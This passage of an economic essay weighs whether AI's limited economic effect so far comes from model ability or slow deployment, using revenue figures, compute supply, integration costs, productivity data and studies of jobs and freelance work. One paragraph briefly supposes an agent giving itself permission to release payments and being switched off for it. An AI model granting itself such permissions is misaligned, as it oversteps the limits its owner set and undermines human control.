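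He limited his claim to tasks rather than whole jobs. He bet that Claude Opus 4.6 could do most of a video editor's tasks if people gave it as much attention over six months as they would give a new editor. But it would need extensive notes and, for now, some continual supervision. An employer would be disappointed if a human editor still needed that after six months, so his bet partly supports Patel on this point.

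### The revenue test

Patel's essay also argues that if models were as good as people, firms would spend trillions of dollars a year on them, because knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions. He said AI companies' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off", or too small by a factor of ten thousand, and attributed the shortfall to the models' limited abilities.

That overstated the gap even at the time. A ten-thousandth of $20 trillion is $2 billion, and Anthropic alone was earning about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that this had risen to $80 billion by the end of October 2026. OpenAI was earning roughly $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to Forlini's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (2026), which brings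 the total for the two companies to about $130 billion.

| Yearly pay used for comparison | The two companies' revenue as a share of it | Pay divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion, a low reading of "tens of trillions" | 1.3% | 77 |
| $20 trillion, a middling one | 0.65% | 154 |
| $50 trillion, Patel's figure for all wages worldwide | 0.26% | 385 |

The gap is now closer to two orders of magnitude than four. These revenue figures are annualised, which usually means that a company multiplies a recent month's revenue by twelve, and Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) warns that the two companies may not measure revenue in the same way. Anthropic's stock-market filing gives a firmer figure of $17 billion for the third quarter, or $68 billion a year, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*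 (2026). Using that figure would lower the total to $118 billion, and adding Google and other sellers would raise it, but neither would change the gap much.

In December 2025, Patel expected models to be generating hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work. Revenue could reach that level well before 2030.

A more basic problem with the test is that revenue depends on price as well as on how much work the models do, and competition can push the price far below the wage. Suppose a model could do all of a clerk's job, which costs the wholesaler $50,000 a year, and rival developers bid the price down to $5,000. If models then took over all $20 trillion of knowledge work on the same terms, developers would earn only $2 trillion. The $130 billion is 6.5% of that total, ten times the share in the table.

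Nobody knows how far prices are below the value of the work. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, a mid-2026 podcast, the chip analyst Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh Patel (no relation) that users keep most of the value. He said the trading firm Jane Street makes far more from the tokens it buys than Anthropic makes in profit from selling them. But prices are well above the cost of computing. By his figures, Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million a year from a megawatt of computing capacity that costs $10 million to $15 million. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by only about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

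A shortage of chips also limits revenue. In the same podcast, Dwarkesh Patel supposed that a gigawatt of computing capacity could run the equivalent of a million white-collar workers. At $100,000 each, they would bring in $100 billion a year. Dylan Patel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a little over five gigawatts each by the end of 2026. Even if their models were as good as people, the two companies could sell only about $1 trillion of work a year at full wages, and that would mean using every chip for customers and none for research. Their actual revenue, $130 billion, is about 13% of that. The figure of a million workers per gigawatt is a guess, so the true share could be very different, but chip supply alone could explain much of the gap between current revenue and tens of trillions of dollars.

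Procurement delays explain less of the gap. Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year. At that pace, revenue today would be about three times as high if every customer had bought six months earlier, and ten times as high if they had bought a year earlier. Both figures overstate the effect of delays, since part of the growth came from better models that customers couldn't have bought earlier. These increases are large, but the gap to $20 trillion is a factor of about 150.

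Patel relies on revenue because his earlier judgements of ability misled him. If someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he writes, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It couldn't, so he concluded that work takes more than he had realised. That is a reasonable lesson, but if he attributes every shortfall in revenue to a missing ability, he rules out slow adoption as an explanation in advance. Low revenue does show that models aren't replacing knowledge workers on a large scale, but not how much of the shortfall comes from ability and how much from price, chips or delay.

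### Agents that do their own integration

Many of the obstacles Amodei lists are office work, such as connecting the model to the accounting system, filling in the security questionnaire, writing the new procedures and training the staff. An agent that was good at office work could do much of this. If firms still find integration slow and expensive, that suggests the agents aren't good enough yet. Patel's argument about the clerk's job would then also apply to the work of installing the agent that replaces the clerk.

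Amodei partly accepts this. He gave the example of old software that a firm has to rewrite before it can use AI fully. He said the model can rewrite the software, but someone has to tell it to.

The evidence from 2026 is encouraging for the technical part. Coding agents already write most of Anthropic's code, and connecting two systems mostly means writing code. Dylan Patel says Codex and Fable can help someone set up a rack of chips to run a freely available model and sell access to it, which he says is "not trivial, but it's not rocket science".

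An advertisement in the notes to the same podcast also describes an agent gathering its own background information. Dwarkesh Patel told a Grok Bot agent what kind of editor he wanted. The agent started several helpers, which searched his emails and messages, read the credits of documentaries he likes and found out who edits for his favourite YouTubers. It then gave him a shortlist. Nobody had to build special software for the search, but Patel was still looking for a person to do the editing.

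Supervision still takes time, though. Even moving Basil Halperin's playlists to Spotify, a very small integration project, took three hours of his attention.

Cheaper integration would make more projects worthwhile. In the earlier example, the wholesaler needed almost three years to recover the cost of connecting a model that saved half of one clerk's time. If an agent cut the cost of building the connection from $40,000 to $10,000 and yearly maintenance from $10,000 to $4,000, the wholesaler would recover its money in about six months.

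Other obstacles depend on people's decisions, so an agent can't simply remove them. The owner has to decide whether the agent may release payments, and would have reason to switch off an agent that gave itself that permission. Suppliers have to agree to a new invoice format. Someone at the wholesaler also has to buy the model and start it, whereas people look for jobs themselves. Byrnes's comparison is with *entrepreneurial* immigrants, and today's models mostly aren't entrepreneurial.

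Daniel Kokotajlo suggests a more ambitious kind of self-integration in his comment on Patel's essay. A large group of agents could talk to customers, work out which missing skill was holding the agents back, build training exercises for it and update the model. Developers do this today with a great deal of human labour. If agents took it over, they could close many of the gaps in their own abilities, but Kokotajlo was describing a possible future system.

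### A weaker model needs more integration

Ability and integration can partly substitute for each other. A very able agent might need only a login and a week working beside the clerk, while a weaker one needs a fixed invoice format, a file of notes on each supplier, a spending limit and a person who checks unusual cases.

Suppose the wholesaler is considering an agent that would handle disputes as well as routine invoices and save $30,000 a year after fees and checking. The owner approves only projects that pay for themselves within two years, so she will spend at most $60,000 on setting it up. Set-up with today's model would cost $90,000, so she turns the project down. A better model that could handle messy invoices might cut the cost to $50,000, which is within her limit. An electronic invoice format shared by the whole industry might cut it by the same amount with no change to the model.

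Patel could look at this firm and say that the model isn't good enough, while Mowshowitz could say that nobody has done the integration. Both would be right. The useful disagreement is about whether improving the model or integrating it would be cheaper or come sooner.

By the same arithmetic, if a new model lowers the cost of set-up, many firms will start using AI soon after its release, even if that cost was what had been stopping them. So the jump in ChatGPT Enterprise use in early 2026, which probably came from better models or products, doesn't show that set-up costs were unimportant.

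Rapid progress in AI models can slow their adoption, as Mowshowitz argued in his earlier reply to Patel. Suppose setting up a model would cost a business owner $60,000 this year but $20,000 next year, when a better model is available. If she waits, she loses the $30,000 the model would have saved her this year but spends $40,000 less on set-up, so she waits. A freeze in model progress would remove that reason for delay.

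### Observations that would favour each side

| What to observe | If ability is the main limit | If deployment is the main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Use of existing models during a long gap between releases | Levels off within months | Keeps rising for years |
| New firms with no old systems | Employ nearly as many people as older rivals | Need far fewer people and win customers from older rivals |
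| An agent with full access to one job for six months | Staff still redo much of its work | Staff rarely correct it |
| Why firms abandon trials | The agent made too many mistakes | Lawyers, budgets or managers stopped it despite good results |
| Integration projects | Specialists still have to connect and watch the agents | Agents finish the technical work in days and then wait for approval |

Some evidence already exists for new firms. Startups built around AI had 25% fewer staff than comparable ones. That is a real difference, but much smaller than we would expect if models could take over most of the work.

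OpenAI's recent sales show why a gap between releases would have to affect every developer. Its annualised revenue was about the same at the end of November as two months earlier, which the report that Forlini cites partly attributes to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. If slow adoption were the only limit, OpenAI's sales should have kept growing as more firms adopted its existing models. But customers could also switch to Anthropic or Google, so the flat revenue may reflect competition more than how much unused value the older models still had.

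## What jobs, profits and productivity figures show so far

Revenue figures show how much firms pay for AI, but not how much they gain from it. If AI were already doing a lot of work, the effects should show up in output per hour, hiring and profits. American productivity is growing faster than it did in the 2010s, and young people are finding it harder to get office jobs. AI is a plausible cause of both changes, but they began before AI agents were widely used.

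### Output per hour

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Output rose at that rate while hours worked stayed the same. The first estimate, published a month earlier, was 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). It was raised almost entirely because of new data on output.

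One quarter is weak evidence because quarterly figures fluctuate a lot. Productivity grew 2.4% over the year to that quarter, so growth must have averaged only about 1.6% in the three quarters before the jump. Revisions can also shrink a jump. Early in 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 5.2%, but it has since lowered that estimate, which is why 4.9% now counts as the fastest rate since 2020.

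| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity has grown 0.8 percentage points a year faster since 2019 than in the previous business cycle, but that rate is about equal to the average since 1947. If AI had caused all of the improvement, its effect would already be twice that of electrification at its peak and about half that of computers.

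### How much of it comes from AI

Erik Brynjolfsson, who developed the J-curve theory with two colleagues, argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI's gains were finally visible. Fortune (2026) reports that revised data lowered the estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy kept growing. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its earlier average of 1.4%, according to Marginal Revolution's *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics* (2026).

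The official figure for productivity growth in 2025 was lower, at 2.2%, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had already revised hours worked downwards by then, so this figure accounts for the weaker job growth that Brynjolfsson pointed to.

Years ago he predicted that productivity growth would average 1.8% in the 2020s, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, and so far it is well above that. He was right that growth would be faster, but that doesn't show that AI caused it.

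The main problem with his explanation is timing. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates the acceleration in productivity to the beginning of 2023, only weeks after ChatGPT came out. Few firms can have gained much from AI that early.

Spending on AI could also raise the figures without anyone using AI productively. The Decoder notes that building AI infrastructure may account for some GDP growth. A data centre adds a lot to output for each hour its builders work, even if its chips later sit idle. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in February's employment, productivity or inflation figures. He said a J-curve might be hiding the gains, or there might not be any.

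A rough calculation suggests that AI could already be raising productivity. In mid-2026, generative AI helped with 6.3% of American work hours. If it cut the time those tasks took by 26 to 36%, as Korinek and his co-authors assume, output per hour would be 2.2 to 3.5% higher than without AI. That amounts to 0.6 to 1 percentage point a year since ChatGPT's release, enough to explain most of the extra growth if workers used all the time they saved to produce more. But AI use was far lower in 2023, so most of this gain would have come later, and something else must have started the acceleration.

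National figures also can't show whether deployment or ability limits AI's economic effect. If deployment is the limit, productivity should rise mainly in the industries that have reorganised most, and keep rising between model releases. If ability is the limit, productivity growth should pick up in many industries soon after a much better model arrives. Productivity grew fast in the third quarter, after a year of rapid progress in AI agents, but one quarter is too little evidence to tell which is the limit.

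### Jobs in the chatbot years

Job studies are easier to interpret when sorted by the AI people were using at the time. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) uses records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 models. The paper counts a response as agentic if it ends with the model calling a software tool, for example to run code or search a database. Such responses made up 8.5% of the tokens in September 2025 and 76.8% a year later. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, and ordinary offices probably changed more slowly. Job figures from before autumn 2025 therefore mostly reflect chatbots and simple assistants.

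The best-known null result from that period is a Danish study that found no effect of chatbots on pay or hours. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than about 2%. Users said they saved only about 3% of their working time, so a large effect on jobs would have been surprising.

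*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), however, found a relative decline in employment among young Americans, using data up to September 2025 from ADP, the country's largest payroll software company. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell 16% relative to other workers, even after the study allowed for changes affecting whole firms, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them, which makes AI a more likely cause. Anthropic also found that fewer young people were starting jobs in exposed occupations.

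*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), which covers 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, found the reverse, with no detectable effect on employment but 6.7% slower real wage growth in the occupations that use Claude most. The slowdown was greatest among the lowest earners and reached 24.3% for service workers. This pattern makes AI a doubtful explanation, because the unusually large pay rises that low-paid workers received after the pandemic were ending anyway.

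### Jobs since agents spread

The evidence for 2026 is also mixed. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), a Yale Budget Lab analysis dated 14 October found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment. The mix of occupations hadn't clearly shifted with AI's arrival either.

Many people expected recent college graduates to suffer first from AI. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, compared this group's unemployment rate in June, July and August 2026 with the rates in earlier summers and with those of older graduates and young people without degrees, and found no significant rise. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate showed no significant increase in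 2026 either.

By contrast, in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) found that unemployment since late 2022 had risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among the young. People in those occupations took longer to find new jobs, though they weren't losing jobs any faster. These results can all be true, because a slowdown in some occupations may barely affect the average for all graduates, and a household survey contains too few recent graduates to detect a small change.

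A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described by Irwin and Brown (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*, also blames slower hiring for a shortfall in white-collar jobs. It estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer of these jobs, or about 4%, than it would have if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. These fit the April 2023 start of the decline better than AI does, because ChatGPT was then five months old and few firms used agents.

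If slow deployment is limiting AI's economic effect, this is roughly what the early years should look like, since a firm can leave a vacancy unfilled long before it reorganises a department. But a firm would also hire fewer juniors if models could do only junior work. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to check whether hiring of experienced staff falls later at firms that keep the same models.

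### Measuring exposure through share prices

Borri and colleagues have the strongest evidence so far on agents specifically. Few companies publish how much they use agents, so the study infers each company's exposure from its share price:

1. Each week, it measures how fast the use of agentic tokens on OpenRouter has grown.
2. Over 26 weeks, it checks whether a company's shares tend to beat the market when agent use grows unusually fast.
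3. It then compares the company's later job advertisements with its earlier ones.

The second step fits this equation for each company:

company's return = a + β × growth in agent use + m × market return + unexplained part

A high β means that a company's shares do well when agent use surges, perhaps because investors expect the company to save on staff or profit from agents in some other way. The study checked β against companies' later regulatory filings. Companies with a β one standard deviation above average were 1.4 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents, compared with an average likelihood of 5.5%.

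The study covers 1,784 listed companies and 34.8 million job advertisements. Companies with a β one standard deviation higher had 2.1% lower growth in advertisements over the next six months, and 3.2% lower growth over nine months. Borri's team also used the release of Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025 as a natural experiment, with each company's β fixed at its value just before the release. Until then, hiring had not differed significantly between companies with high and low β. Over the next six months, companies with a β one standard deviation higher had 4.7% lower growth in advertisements. There was no significant effect for senior jobs, and advertised pay didn't fall.

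The timing raises doubts about what caused this. The estimated effect was largest in January 2026, at 7.6%, and shrank to 5.4% by June, while the number of agentic tokens rose thirteenfold. The monthly estimates are imprecise, but if agents were taking over the work, the effect should have grown. Managers may instead have held back on hiring because they expected agents to take over soon. Among industries, the effect was largest in health care, and it's hard to see why coding agents would replace people there first.

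Differences in β also explain less than 1% of the variation in companies' advertisements. The average effect may still be real, but other things matter far more to any one company's hiring. Because the study compares companies with each other, it can't show how many jobs the whole economy lost. Someone an exposed company didn't hire may have found work elsewhere.

If the effect is real, its speed supports the view that the models' ability had been the limit, because companies reacted within months of a better product. If slow reorganisation had been the limit, the change would have been gradual. But the release combined a better model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with new tools for delegating long tasks, so part of the product's improvement came from the tools.

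### Freelance work

Companies can stop using freelancers without laying off employees or redesigning a department. A shop that needs ten product descriptions can try a chatbot first and hire no one if the result is good enough. So if models could already do this work well, demand for freelancers should have fallen a lot.

Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork, who completed about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7%. A freelancer's education, job history and client ratings became 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, and price became more useful. Clients seem to treat freelancers in these fields as more interchangeable, perhaps because AI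 helps weaker ones produce acceptable work.

A 7% fall is small if models could do most of these jobs unaided. It fits better with models that could do some of the jobs and help freelancers with the rest. Contract counts may miss part of AI's effect, though, because they still include jobs that a freelancer is paid to do in an hour with a chatbot.

Demand for small jobs may have fallen faster since agents spread. 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork's managers said in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. It also cites third-party counts showing that all projects on Upwork fell by 19.1% in the first half of 2026 and entry-level ones by 29.3%, so entry-level projects fell about 13% relative to all projects. The general fall could have many causes, including clients moving to other platforms. The extra fall in entry-level work is easier to link to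 AI, since agents do best on small, well-specified jobs.

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Upwork, compares the jobs that clients post with what people use ChatGPT for. Content writing made up 14.5% of the sampled ChatGPT conversations. Between early 2023 and early 2025, writing jobs on Upwork fell more than twice as fast as jobs overall. Video and animation, which people use ChatGPT for much less, gained share.

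Of 63 kinds of work, 43 fit this pattern and 20 don't. The pattern doesn't fully explain changes in software work. In the year to early 2026, web development's share of Upwork postings fell by two percentage points while mobile development's rose by 2.3, although coding agents are good at both. The study gives only shares of postings, so a category's share can rise while its number of jobs falls. Both companies also benefit from the conclusion that AI leaves plenty of work for freelancers.

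AI also creates some freelance work. Fixed-price projects that involve AI have budgets 52% larger than similar projects without it. Hourly AI contracts run for 41% more hours in their first 90 days, at almost the same hourly rate. Clients appear to be ordering bigger projects, such as a chatbot connected to a company's other software. The exposure studies couldn't count this new work, some of which is the integration that firms need before they can use AI fully.

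### Profits and what executives report

Profits per unit of output at American non-financial corporations rose 18.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Workers' share of business output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947. Both would happen if firms were replacing staff with AI. But the figures include companies that sell chips and computing power to AI developers, so they mix profits from supplying AI with profits from using it. In February, Slok found no sign of AI in the profit margins or earnings forecasts of large listed companies outside the seven biggest technology firms.

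Low profits wouldn't prove that AI is useless. If all wholesalers use AI to halve the cost of handling invoices, competition will force them to pass most of the saving on to customers.

*The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from MIT's NANDA project, found that 20% of organisations had piloted a custom AI tool and 5% had put one into regular use. On those figures, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded. Sceptics often say that 95% of company AI pilots fail, a figure that comes from the same report. The report relied on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses and a review of about 300 publicly announced AI projects, which isn't a representative sample of firms. The tools were built on models from mid-2025 or earlier.

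A much better survey also found small effects. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues questioned almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, using samples chosen to represent firms of different sizes and industries. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Such light use suggests that the effects were small partly because firms deployed AI poorly, though executives might use AI more if it were more capable.

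In a survey published in February 2026, executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7%. The productivity gain works out to almost half a percentage point a year, slightly more than electrification added at its peak. The survey came out before most of the year's improvement in agents, so the executives may have expected too little.
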